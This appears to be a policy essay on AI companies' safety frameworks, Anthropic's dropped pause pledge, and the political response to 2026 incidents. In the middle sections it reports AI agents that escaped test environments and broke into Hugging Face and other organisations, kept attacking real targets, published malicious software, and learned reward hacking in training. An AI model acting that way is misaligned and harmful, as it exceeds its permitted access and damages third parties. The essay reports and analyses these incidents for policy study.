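The model can be extended to include customers who pay for reliability. Suppose their payments make up for a fraction r of the speed a team loses by taking precautions. A team that cuts corners then gains only 1 − r times as much as before, and when teams know nothing, safety becomes μ ÷ [en(1 − r)]. For two fully hostile teams with μ = 1, the chance of disaster falls from 50% to about 38% if r is 0.2, and to zero if r is 0.5.

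This helps only with precautions that customers notice. A bank can tell when a chatbot invents an account balance, but it can't easily check whether the developer has protected the model's weights from a foreign intelligence agency. Most victims of an AI-designed pathogen would not be the developer's customers.

The race also happens only once in the model, and the winner takes everything. Real companies release new AI models every few months, learn from each other's accidents, and can reward or punish each other for how they behave. Armstrong and colleagues mention that teams could agree to be safer than they would be at the equilibrium. Anthropic's first policy was an attempt to start something like that without waiting for an agreement.

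### How safety frameworks spread

Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, was a set of conditional promises. If tests showed that a model could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would have to apply a stricter set of safeguards, which it called an AI Safety Level. Anthropic described the next level in detail and left the later ones mostly undefined. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's statement that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work couldn't keep up.

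Anthropic hoped to start a "race to the top", in which rivals would copy its safety policy and governments would later turn it into law. Anthropic (2026) counts the effect on rivals as a success because OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks "within a few months". OpenAI took three months and Google DeepMind took eight.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reasons besides Anthropic's example to publish safety frameworks. ARC Evals, a small testing organisation now called METR, had been developing the same idea and had advised Anthropic on its policy. Before the Bletchley summit, the British government asked leading companies to publish their safety policies, and OpenAI replied in October 2023 by describing a framework it was already writing. Google DeepMind published its framework on 17 May 2024, four days before the next summit, in Seoul.

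At the Seoul summit, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit of February 2025 and to say at what point a model's risks would become intolerable. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that point. Meta and xAI, both signatories, published first versions of their frameworks in the weeks before the deadline. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues point out in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) that the companies had helped to shape the commitments, perhaps partly to avoid regulation. By early 2026, 11 companies besides Anthropic had frameworks, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI.

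Suppose Anthropic was 60% likely to publish its safety policy by the end of 2023. The chance that at least three frontier developers had similar frameworks by June 2024 might have been 75% if it did and 45% if it didn't. Anthropic's decision then explains about 9% of the variance in whether they had them. For the end of 2025, after two summits and laws in California and the EU, 97% and 92% seem reasonable estimates of the same chances, and the decision explains about 1% of the variance. Anthropic probably had more influence on the form of the frameworks than on whether they existed, since the other companies also built theirs around capability thresholds.

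### Anthropic withdraws its pledge

As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described itself as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. That month, Anthropic applied its third level of safeguards for the first time, including programs that screen conversations for help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic wasn't certain that its model had crossed the threshold for these safeguards, but could no longer rule that out.

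The pledge had always had exceptions, which Williams and Freund trace through its versions. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024 it could loosen them if a competitor was about to pass one of its thresholds without equivalent safeguards. That is an ordinary event in a competitive industry, but the exception was in a footnote, and many people thought the pledge was binding.

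Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards, but protection against theft by the most capable governments, for example, is now only a recommendation. The company also promised to publish a "roadmap" of nonbinding safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on its models' risks.

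Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. The main one was that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic's tests also often gave unclear results. Its models passed the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it couldn't show that the risk was low, but passing them didn't prove that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available before they finished. Governments had done less than Anthropic expected, and one company could not provide some of the eventually necessary safeguards alone.

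Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, put the first reason more simply when he told TIME that unilateral promises made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* notes that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently said much the same. A month earlier, according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help*, they were among the AI leaders at the World Economic Forum in Davos who thought it would probably be better for everyone if they slowed down. The two heads both want to slow down but won't do it alone, which is the position Armstrong and colleagues described.

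Holden Karnofsky, formerly of Open Philanthropy, led the work on the new version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* he wrote that he was "affirmatively excited" about it. He thought the old policy had harmful side effects, which Williams and Freund also describe. If a model crossed a threshold, Anthropic could have to pay for very expensive safeguards or stop work, so its staff had a reason to conclude that the model hadn't crossed it.

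Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. The first is when it has a highly capable model, meaning one that could do two years of recent AI progress in one, and no competitor is close to having one. The second is when every competitor with such a model can show that its risks are under control and Anthropic can't yet match them. Neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival. The first promise looks very much like the race model's result when everyone's capability is public, in which the leader's safety is Δ ÷ e and falls to zero as its lead, Δ, disappears.

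### The critics

Transformer's newsletter article *The end of voluntary pauses* treated the change as the end of an era in which companies promised to restrain themselves. Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* ended an experiment in self-government. He accepted that Anthropic had reserved the right to change its policy, but many people had relied on the pledge, and he thought breaking it would make later agreements between companies harder to reach. Yudkowsky wrote that he had never believed in the policy and asked people to notice that he had been right to call it empty. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of Mowshowitz's post wanted to give Yudkowsky credit but couldn't find where he had said so beforehand.

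In another LessWrong discussion about Karnofsky's post, a defender of such policies argued that they were always meant to become regulation, and that this was now extremely unlikely. A critic replied that Anthropic had never made clear when it would actually pause, because the decision ultimately depended on whether its leaders thought a pause was a good idea. Both have a point, but the defender was too pessimistic about regulation. California, New York and the EU had by then adopted rules that require safety frameworks, though none requires a pause.

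Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute said in *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* that Anthropic had always concentrated on future catastrophes and neglected ordinary harm from the chatbots it already sold. In her view, the company had only dropped a "veneer of safety" that it used for marketing.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later accepted most of it. They thought Anthropic could keep its promise and fall behind, keep it but use the exception while pretending that little had changed, or drop it and explain why. They preferred the last option, but worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without adding anything in return. They also thought that if Anthropic's argument about competition was right, the company should campaign harder for regulation that binds everyone.

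The worry about copying may rest on the wrong order of events. Google DeepMind had already described some of its strictest safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry in February 2025. Two months later, OpenAI added a clause letting it lower its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous system. Three companies with different owners and founders arrived at nearly the same exception within about a year, which is good evidence of a structural incentive.

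Chance may have affected when Anthropic dropped its unconditional pledge. The company blamed an "anti-regulatory political climate", which resulted partly from a close election. If Anthropic had a 35% chance of keeping the pledge until the end of 2026 under Harris and a 15% chance under Trump, the election explains about 5% of the variance in whether it kept the pledge.

### What the frameworks bind companies to do

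Coggins and colleagues classified each clause of OpenAI's April 2025 framework by whether it demands, requests, encourages or merely allows an action. They found that it requests tests in three areas (biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself) but demands none. OpenAI gave no testing priority to 21 of the 24 categories in a list of AI risks compiled at MIT. A group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, but the chief executive chooses its members and can reject its advice or decide without it.

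OpenAI's board can reverse Altman's decisions. Coggins and colleagues doubt that this power means much, because the board dismissed him in 2023 and took him back five days later. They also say he helps lead the board's safety committee, but he left it in September 2024, seven months before OpenAI published this framework. Few company policies of any kind would meet their strict standard, because no document can force its author to comply. They also looked at only one company. The clause about rivals lets OpenAI lower its safeguards only if it first confirms that the rival's system exists, publicly admits what it is doing, judges that the overall risk won't rise much, and stays more protective than the rival.

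Even if every company kept to that last condition, safeguards could still fall step by step. If one company provides 80% of full protection and a second provides 90%, the second can drop to 81%. The first can't then use the same excuse to go lower, because it would have to stay above 81%. Safeguards therefore stop falling unless a less careful company enters the market, and new companies have kept entering in recent years.

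SB 53 gave the companies' promises some legal force from January 2026, because California can fine a large developer that doesn't follow its published framework. Fines are capped at $1 million per violation, which is trivial for these companies. Such a law also gives companies a reason to promise less. Anthropic deals with this by publishing a separate compliance framework for its legal duties, so its more ambitious goals remain voluntary.

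Anthropic has a short record on its roadmap goals. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company finished one in October 2026, almost three months early, by building an automated system to find ways around its own biological weapons filters. Anthropic compared the system with outside hackers to whom it had offered rewards. The company both set this goal and judged whether it had met it, and Williams and Freund see that as the weakness in the whole arrangement.

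### Do worried founders run safer companies?

If founders' beliefs matter, companies founded because of the dangers of AI should behave differently from the rest. The Future of Life Institute asks a panel of experts to grade AI companies on safety. SaferAI, a French charity, scores the quality of the companies' safety frameworks. Both sets of results below predate version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework.

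| Company | First framework | Published position on stopping | Institute's grade, December 2025 | SaferAI's score, July 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | September 2023 | Will delay if it has a clear lead, or to match rivals that are all demonstrably safe | C+ | 35% |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | Requires safeguards at high risk levels, but may lower them if a rival releases a dangerous system | C+ | 33% |
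| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | Treats some of the strictest safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry | C | 20% |
| Meta | February 2025 | Promised in 2025 to stop developing a model if it couldn't reduce a critical risk | D | 22% |
| xAI | February 2025, as a draft | Set limits on test scores, such as a model lying in fewer than half of its answers on one test | D | 18% |

The highest grades fit the claim fairly well, but the lowest fit it badly. People who feared AI started Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind, which have the Institute's three best grades. But Musk, who founded xAI, feared it too. He had paid for some of the first academic research on AI safety and signed the letter calling for a pause, yet xAI missed its own deadline for finishing its framework and released a leading model, Grok 4, in July 2025 without the usual safety report. Meta's founder had never shared those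 fears, yet Meta's published promise to stop was firmer than Anthropic's is now.

Five companies are too few to separate the effect of beliefs from the effect of their other differences. Anthropic earns most of its money from businesses, which care more about reliability than casual users. Meta gave away its models' weights for years, so it couldn't control how people used them. xAI was the newest of the five and was trying to catch up. Researchers who care about safety also choose where to work, as Jan Leike did when he left OpenAI for Anthropic, so differences that began with the founders can grow without their involvement.

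The graders may also favour Anthropic without meaning to. They come from much the same circle as its founders, and they reward companies for publishing the kinds of documents Anthropic invented. SaferAI put Google DeepMind below Meta, so even the ranking depends on what the graders count.

In the week that Anthropic dropped its pledge, it was also refusing the Pentagon's demand to let the military use its Claude models for "all lawful uses". CP24's *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise* (2026) reports both decisions, which seem to conflict. The refusal put a powerful customer's business at risk, while a pause could have lost Anthropic its place among the leading developers. Its founders seem to have been more willing to risk losing money for their beliefs than to risk falling behind.

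In November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security work could keep up, although no pledge required it to (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The announcement followed pauses in training at OpenAI and a year of incidents, so competition was no longer the only pressure, and the old pledge was a poor guide to when Anthropic would stop. The company's shares rose on the news (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). Investors may have valued the caution, or they may have concluded that a model too dangerous to release would be very profitable later.

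In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay from the same month, Amodei argues that the size of the risk depends heavily on the choices of the people who build AI. The comparison of companies partly supports this. Founders seem to affect how much a company tests, publishes and spends on safety, at least while it can do these things and still keep up with competitors. Cases in which a founder's beliefs alone made a company accept falling behind are much harder to find.

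### No shared plan for an emergency

Even a company that follows its framework perfectly controls only its own models. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) points out that the frameworks are almost entirely about preventing harm inside one company and contain no common plan for when prevention fails. For example, if a model copied itself out of a laboratory but then failed to improve itself, its developer, rival companies, cloud companies and the government would have to decide what to do, and some would be discussing it for the first time.

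Mengesha attributes the gap to the fact that a company that slows down or keeps staff on standby bears the whole burden, while everybody shares the benefit. Companies also prefer to keep their intentions vague, because a firm promise about what they would do in a crisis leaves them less room to bargain with regulators and competitors. The problem gets worse when nobody knows where the danger begins. In experiments modelled on climate change, players contribute to a fund that must reach a certain size to prevent a disaster. When they don't know the required size, contributions collapse, even among players who would prefer to cooperate. Anthropic's trouble in deciding whether its models had crossed a threshold suggests that AI companies are in a similar position.

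His remedy is a public register. An independent panel would write a set of emergency scenarios, and companies and government agencies would file plans covering what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The register's staff would look for gaps and conflicting plans. Companies with good plans might get easier access to government contracts, and those that failed to act on their plans could lose a deposit.

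In the race model, companies that learn how close their rivals are may cut corners, which is one reason for caution. But a plan for responding to an accident needn't reveal how capable a company's models are. The register also needs a public authority to run it and impose the penalties, and this is a more serious difficulty because companies have the same reasons to resist that authority as they have to avoid making the plans. Mengesha accepts that disclosure without penalties wouldn't solve the underlying problem, but argues that it would be better than having companies make up their responses separately during a crisis.

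## Rogue agents and the return of safety to politics, 2026

AI companies still had no shared plan for an emergency in July 2026, when OpenAI's models attacked another company. OpenAI was testing how well its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, could exploit weaknesses in software. The agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models. They ran their own code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private collections of code, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and OpenAI concluded that they were trying to complete the test.

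OpenAI didn't realise at first that it was responsible. After an internal investigation, it asked Hugging Face to cancel its login credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so (Willison, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, 2026). OpenAI (2026) announced the attack on 21 July.

Within three weeks, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed similar incidents, and OpenAI another. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reports that many of them came from tests by Irregular, a contractor that checks new models for hacking skills. Britain's AI Security Institute also reported unauthorised actions in its own tests, according to Digital Trends' *Meta confirms its AI hacked another company's system*.

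| Disclosed | Whose models | Who ran the test | What the models did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 21 July | OpenAI | OpenAI | Broke into Hugging Face and other services |
| 30 July | Anthropic | Irregular | Broke into three organisations |
| Early August | OpenAI | Irregular | Broke into a website |
| Early August | OpenAI and Anthropic | Britain's AI Security Institute | Took 19 unauthorised actions online in 122 runs |
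| Early August | Meta | Irregular | Broke into another company's system |

### Were the incidents luck?

The table contains less independent evidence than it seems to, although several developers having the same kind of accident within weeks suggests a common cause. Irregular ran three of the five sets of tests, and its spokesperson told Martin that they involved "the exact same evaluation-environment issue". Its test network was connected to the internet by mistake, and the name of a made-up company in one exercise also belonged to a real website. If Irregular's engineers had noticed the internet connection, the table would have three fewer rows. The Irregular cases therefore count as roughly one when judging how likely such incidents were, which leaves three separate test settings.

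Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* calls the disclosures "not materially separate incidents". Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, called the account heavy on "marketing spin", according to The Blaze's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026). His complaint is fair, because the models didn't all do the same thing. In four runs, Anthropic's Claude models found evidence that the company they were attacking was real but kept attacking it. In another run, a model published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems.

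The American publication Effort put all the blame on the contractor and Anthropic. Its main evidence, relayed in Azernews' *Israeli cyber firm blamed for AI hacking breaches*, is that the hacking stopped once engineers told the models not to attack real systems. This is good evidence that better instructions would have prevented the Irregular incidents. But it doesn't explain the attack on Hugging Face, in which nobody had given the agents internet access by mistake.

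Irregular also argues that the incidents reveal nothing notable about any particular model, since most frontier models could easily have broken into the poorly protected website. That may reassure Irregular's customers, but it also means that almost any developer's leading model might eventually have done the same in that position.

An incident was very unlikely in any single run. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found three incidents, or about one in every 47,000 runs. At that rate, a company that performs 1,000 runs has a 2% chance of at least one incident, while a company that performs as many as Anthropic reviewed has a 95% chance. This calculation assumes that the runs are independent, which isn't quite true because the same flawed exercise appears many times. But companies test more models every year, and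 over enough runs even a tiny risk per run makes an incident likely.

There were warning signs before the Hugging Face attack. Axios reports that an OpenAI team saw agents reaching the internet without permission in May, and that on 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm that on-call staff judged too minor to stop the test. OpenAI also found that it had probably encouraged the behaviour in training. When the tools they were supposed to use didn't work, some agents broke into parts of their environment to get the answer, and the training system rewarded them for finishing the task. Amodei and colleagues had warned about this kind of reward hacking in 2016. Other large developers train agents in broadly similar ways, and METR had already documented dozens of comparable incidents across all the major companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent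 root cause investigations*.

By the start of 2026, some developer's agents were very likely to break into somebody else's computers within a year or two. Chance had more influence on which developer was responsible and who the victim was. An obscure firm might never have traced the intruder.

### How the public found out

Luck played a larger part in the discovery of the incidents than in the incidents themselves. During the alarm of 27 June, the staff on duty considered stopping the test, which would have been a small change. If they had stopped it, Hugging Face might have had no break-in to report in July, and Anthropic would have had no obvious reason to search 141,006 old runs that month. The Irregular cases could have stayed unnoticed in company records for some time. The disclosures clustered because companies began looking at the same time, so the cluster is weak evidence of how often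 the incidents happened.

Suppose there was a 60% chance of a public break-in by a developer's agents in July. The chance that at least two other companies would disclose break-ins by the end of September might have been 85% with the July break-in and 30% without it. Whether the July break-in happened would then explain about 31% of the variance in whether those disclosures came by the end of September. If the chances of disclosure by the end of 2027 were 99% with it and 95% without it, it would explain under 2% of the variance for that date.

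Even after the disclosures, OpenAI controlled much of what outsiders learned. It asked METR and another research group, Redwood Research, to analyse the attack, but only the events between 7 and 13 July, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out. That period excluded the warnings in May and June, as well as 19 July, when OpenAI's agents broke into the company's own systems and could read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI did describe those events in its own report.

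### Why Coxon's resignation spread

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years helping to train models at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced in a thread on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) puts the thread at 169 million views after five days, 28 times as many as Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI received in 2024. X counts a view whenever it displays a post, so the number of people who saw the thread was much smaller.

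Leike was far better known among researchers, but he complained about one company's priorities, which most people had no reason to care about in May 2024. People could understand Coxon's message without knowing OpenAI's internal politics, and he posted it seven weeks after OpenAI admitted the Hugging Face attack. That same week, Anthropic disclosed a fourth case of its models breaking into real systems, according to The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon*. Readers who would once have dismissed him as a crank had been reading about rogue agents all summer.

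He also gave up money to say it. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* reports him saying that he left two months before he would have received any Anthropic shares, while earlier researchers who resigned over safety had usually collected theirs. He still owned shares in OpenAI, so his criticism could cost him money there too. However, he told Axios that he hadn't personally seen Anthropic compromise on safety, and that he was worried about where the industry was heading.

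Then his former colleagues agreed with him. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction from AI in the next decade at more than 10% without stronger regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Marcus Williams, who monitors agents at OpenAI, put it at 70%. Companies usually answer a critic who resigns with silence or a polite denial, which would have given people less to share.

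The warning reached an unusually broad audience. TRT Haber's Turkish report *Yapay zeka şirketi Anthropic araştırmacısı Coxon'un istifası yankı uyandırdı* lists the investor Bill Ackman, the former presidential candidate Andrew Yang, the vaccine critic Alex Berenson and the left-wing presenter Krystal Ball among those who shared it. These people agree on very little, and each has followers who would ignore the other three. Chance also played a part. Early shares by famous accounts make later shares more likely, just as drawing a colour from a Pólya urn makes that colour more likely to be drawn again, and nobody could have predicted which of several similar threads would spread widely. Employees of AI companies had also argued for slowing down in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, but it had many signatories and so lacked the story of one person resigning.

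Timing looks like the most important difference. The same thread in the spring of 2024 would probably have reached about as many people as Leike's did. Coxon seemed to think the incidents mattered too. According to Dalmacija Danas' *Radio je najmoćniji AI na svijetu, ali je dao otkaz*, he wrote that warnings such as the Hugging Face attack had made it more feasible for American laboratories to agree to slow down.

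Four days after the resignation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate how fast they advance, and that governments cooperate across borders. He said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". But Anthropic would keep building more powerful models, which Coxon had objected to.

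Amodei had probably been thinking about a programme of that kind before the thread appeared. Suppose there was a 30% chance that an insider's warning would spread this widely in early September, and that Amodei was 80% likely to publish such a proposal by the end of the month if one did and 45% likely otherwise. The warning would then explain about 10% of the variance in whether he published by then. If the chances of publishing by the end of the year were 92% and 85%, it would explain less than 1%. Sam Altman also said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026, mainly because of safety concerns. Globes' *כך הצליח ציוץ של חוקר בן 27 לדחות הנפקה של טריליון ד'* leaves open whether Coxon caused the delay or only gave Altman an occasion to announce a delay he had already planned.

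### Pauses, pledges and state laws

OpenAI paused some of its work on new models in August and delayed the release of its next one, Astra. In September it stopped training its most capable models again, after finding that its agents had probed American government websites, AP reported. In November Anthropic paused general releases, nine months after dropping its promise to pause. Each company stopped because of what its own models had done or might do, and neither waited for its rivals to stop. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model, a disaster can happen only at the end. The incidents of 2026 were small disasters in the middle of the race, and a company could lose customers or face prosecutors because of them. Alabama's attorney general had sent OpenAI a subpoena by late August.

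The White House responded with a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September. AP described it as a promise to "self-police". The commitments Joe Biden obtained in 2023 were also voluntary. Trump had revoked Biden's executive order, so he had no wish to copy Biden. Both presidents still began with voluntary pledges, which is good evidence for a structural explanation. Neither had a law on frontier models to enforce, and both depended on the companies for knowledge of the technology.

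States had more freedom, though the White House tried to limit it. In September California added a framework for independent audits, which had been part of the bill that Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. In Utah, Republican legislator Doug Fiefia proposed a bill with the same computing and revenue thresholds as California's SB 53. It passed a House committee without opposition, but on 12 February the White House wrote to the leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which died there, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Trump's staff have far more influence over Republican leaders in Utah than over Democrats in Sacramento. Their opposition apparently mattered less to Republican voters. In June Fiefia challenged a sitting senator in the party's primary and won with 69.5% of the vote.

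### Three readings of the response

The timing of this activity suggests that real events alarmed people, but the contents of the first bill fit that explanation less well. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes the bill, which Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that it covers only incidents outside structured testing, and only systems that a company offers to others. The Hugging Face attack began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI hadn't released, so the bill might not have applied to it. The sponsors had probably written most of the text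 beforehand and used the attack as their opportunity, as policy entrepreneurs do when a window opens.

A more suspicious reading is that the companies wanted rules that suited them. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would have stopped states from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on developers. One moderate national law is easier for a company to comply with than strict laws in several states. But the companies' caution also delayed their products, and openly admitting that their software had broken into strangers' computers was an unlikely way to win influence. After the midterms, Hashim (2026) predicted in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that companies would soften their opposition to regulation because they feared a Democratic Congress. If he is right, they were adapting to rules they expected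 rather than asking for them.

In *Locked Down*, Leicht places the response in a much longer history in which early nation states disarmed the aristocrats and warlords who could challenge them, and later ones took control of tanks, missiles and surveillance. He expects governments to treat AI the same way, because a system that can attack infrastructure threatens their monopoly on violence. They are able to do so because AI depends on large data centres, fragile investment and official goodwill. Companies accept requests that aren't legally binding, partly because they fear what officials would do if they refused and partly because their own products worry them. Leicht cites as signs of this that officials are considering restrictions on models anyone can download, limits on who may use the strongest systems, and a shift of influence from technology entrepreneurs to intelligence agencies.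 He doesn't think anybody planned it. Officials improvise and often partly reverse their measures, but usually leave some of them in place.

Leicht's reading explains why the Pentagon was demanding unrestricted use of Claude in February, five months before the attack on Hugging Face. It doesn't explain chip policy as well, because a government determined to control a strategic technology would be unlikely to begin by selling it to its main rival. Licensing records that a House committee released in November show that the administration had approved nearly 880,000 advanced chips for Chinese buyers by May, although none had shipped (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). In November the Commerce Department tightened one export rule, but Trump also pressed Nvidia's directors to reinstate Jensen Huang, who had resigned as chief executive over an affair with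 a suspected Chinese intelligence asset.

The three readings predict different things about laws and policies that governments have still to write:

| What to watch | If alarm drives the response | If companies shape it | If states are taking control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Years without new incidents | Interest fades | Companies keep asking for one national rule | Control tightens anyway |
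| Who sees test results | Regulators and the public | Auditors the companies choose | Security agencies, in secret |
| Stricter state laws | Survive | Federal law overrides them | Federal law overrides them |
| Military use of risky models | The same limits as for everyone | Whatever customers will pay for | Looser limits than for the public |

Private messages would be better evidence than any of these. The lawsuit over OpenAI's founding showed how far people's later explanations can differ from what they wrote at the time. Senator Ed Markey joked after the midterms that Democrats would "need to plant new forests" for their subpoenas. If those subpoenas obtain the messages company heads and White House officials sent each other between July and September 2026, they could answer many of the open questions.

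On present evidence, alarm best explains when governments and companies acted, but not why so much of the response was voluntary. Companies and the White House both preferred voluntary measures.

### Congress before the election

The Senate had its own chance to act in September. On 10 September, two days after Coxon resigned, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill the following week. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had pressed leaders for a vote on a bill of their own. By 16 September the window to pass anything before the midterms was "essentially shut", according to Everett and Gold (2026) in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*. On 29 September the same reporters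 wrote in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill in time.

Coxon's thread may have been the most widely seen warning about AI yet written, but legislators were about to go home to campaign. If he had resigned in June, the Senate would have had several more weeks to work, although it would not yet have had the Hugging Face attack to discuss.

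### The midterms

On 3 November Democrats won both houses of Congress by larger margins than almost anyone had predicted. Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026) summarises a column by Casey Newton, who attributes the result mainly to high prices, the conflict with Iran and corruption, with anger about AI as another strong influence. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa unseated Governor Greg Abbott after promising an immediate halt to new data centres. Elon Musk spent nearly half a billion dollars during the campaign and gained very little from it. Leading the Future, a fund backed by Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, lost the only competitive race it had entered in South Carolina.

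Voters also approved local limits on data centres, with counts of these measures ranging from over 30 to over 40. Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* points out that 21 of them were in Ohio, and that some were zoning or approval rules rather than bans. The institute generally opposes regulation, but its point is sound, since local votes concentrated in one state don't show what voters nationally want.

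Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their choice. Because the question combined the two subjects, voters angry about their electricity bills gave the same answer as voters afraid of extinction, and only the second group cares much about how OpenAI tests its agents. Hashim expects strong legislation to follow, but agrees that AI doesn't seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

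In 2026, as in 2024, an election decided mostly by other things changed the prospects for AI policy. The president's party usually loses seats in a midterm, so part of the result was predictable. The size of the loss and the Democratic victories in places like Kansas were much harder to foresee.

### What the new Congress can do

Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, gave an influential early interpretation of the result. 80,000 Hours is a charity that gives career advice and encourages people to work on AI risk, so he was speaking as someone who wants much stronger rules. Most of his facts match the counts reported in the news, which are not certified results.

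| Wiblin's claim | What other reports show |
| --- | --- |
| Democrats have at least 250 House seats | At least 259, against 173 for Republicans, by 1 December |
| They have 56 Senate seats | The same |
| They hadn't won Kansas in 100 years | Their first Senate win there since 1932, or 94 years |
| They won Texas by 11 points and took every state office | They won the governorship and "many" other offices, but the reports give no overall margin |
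| AI was perhaps the fourth or fifth most important issue | The 56% in the exit poll doesn't rank AI against other issues |
| A veto override takes 67 senators and 290 representatives | Correct if every member votes |

The Kansas date comes from Franzen's *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (2026), and the seat totals come from Lau and colleagues.

With 56 senators, Democrats need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. That looks achievable, since Hawley and several other Republicans already want rules. Even Ted Cruz, who led the attempt to stop states from regulating AI in 2025, said he hoped the parties would find common ground on "catastrophic risk", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*.

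Overriding Trump's veto is much harder. Even if every Democrat voted yes, 11 of the 44 Republican senators and, on the December count, 31 of the 173 House Republicans would have to vote against a president from their own party. The National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* doubts that every Democrat would vote yes, because Democrats disagree about licensing, liability and taxes.

Public support helps safety legislation less than the polls suggest. Wiblin reports that four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, want to keep safety rules even if they slow AI down. Californians favoured SB 1047 by a wide margin in 2024, and Newsom vetoed it anyway. Opinion limits politicians when voters punish them for ignoring it, and in November they punished Republicans mostly for other things. Opinion may matter more for data centres, which people can see and blame for their bills.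 On 9 November the outgoing Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would, among other things, protect electricity customers from the costs of data centres. The vote was only procedural, but the margin exceeded the two-thirds needed to override a veto.

Congress can also put AI measures into bills that the president can't easily veto. Wiblin suggests using the annual defence bill and the laws that fund the government to strengthen the federal body that tests AI models, formerly the AI Safety Institute. In November leaders of both parties in the House supported adding limits on chip exports to the defence bill. Trump vetoed a defence bill in December 2020, and Congress overrode him within ten days. He may therefore veto such a bill again, but members of his party will vote against him to get the military its money.

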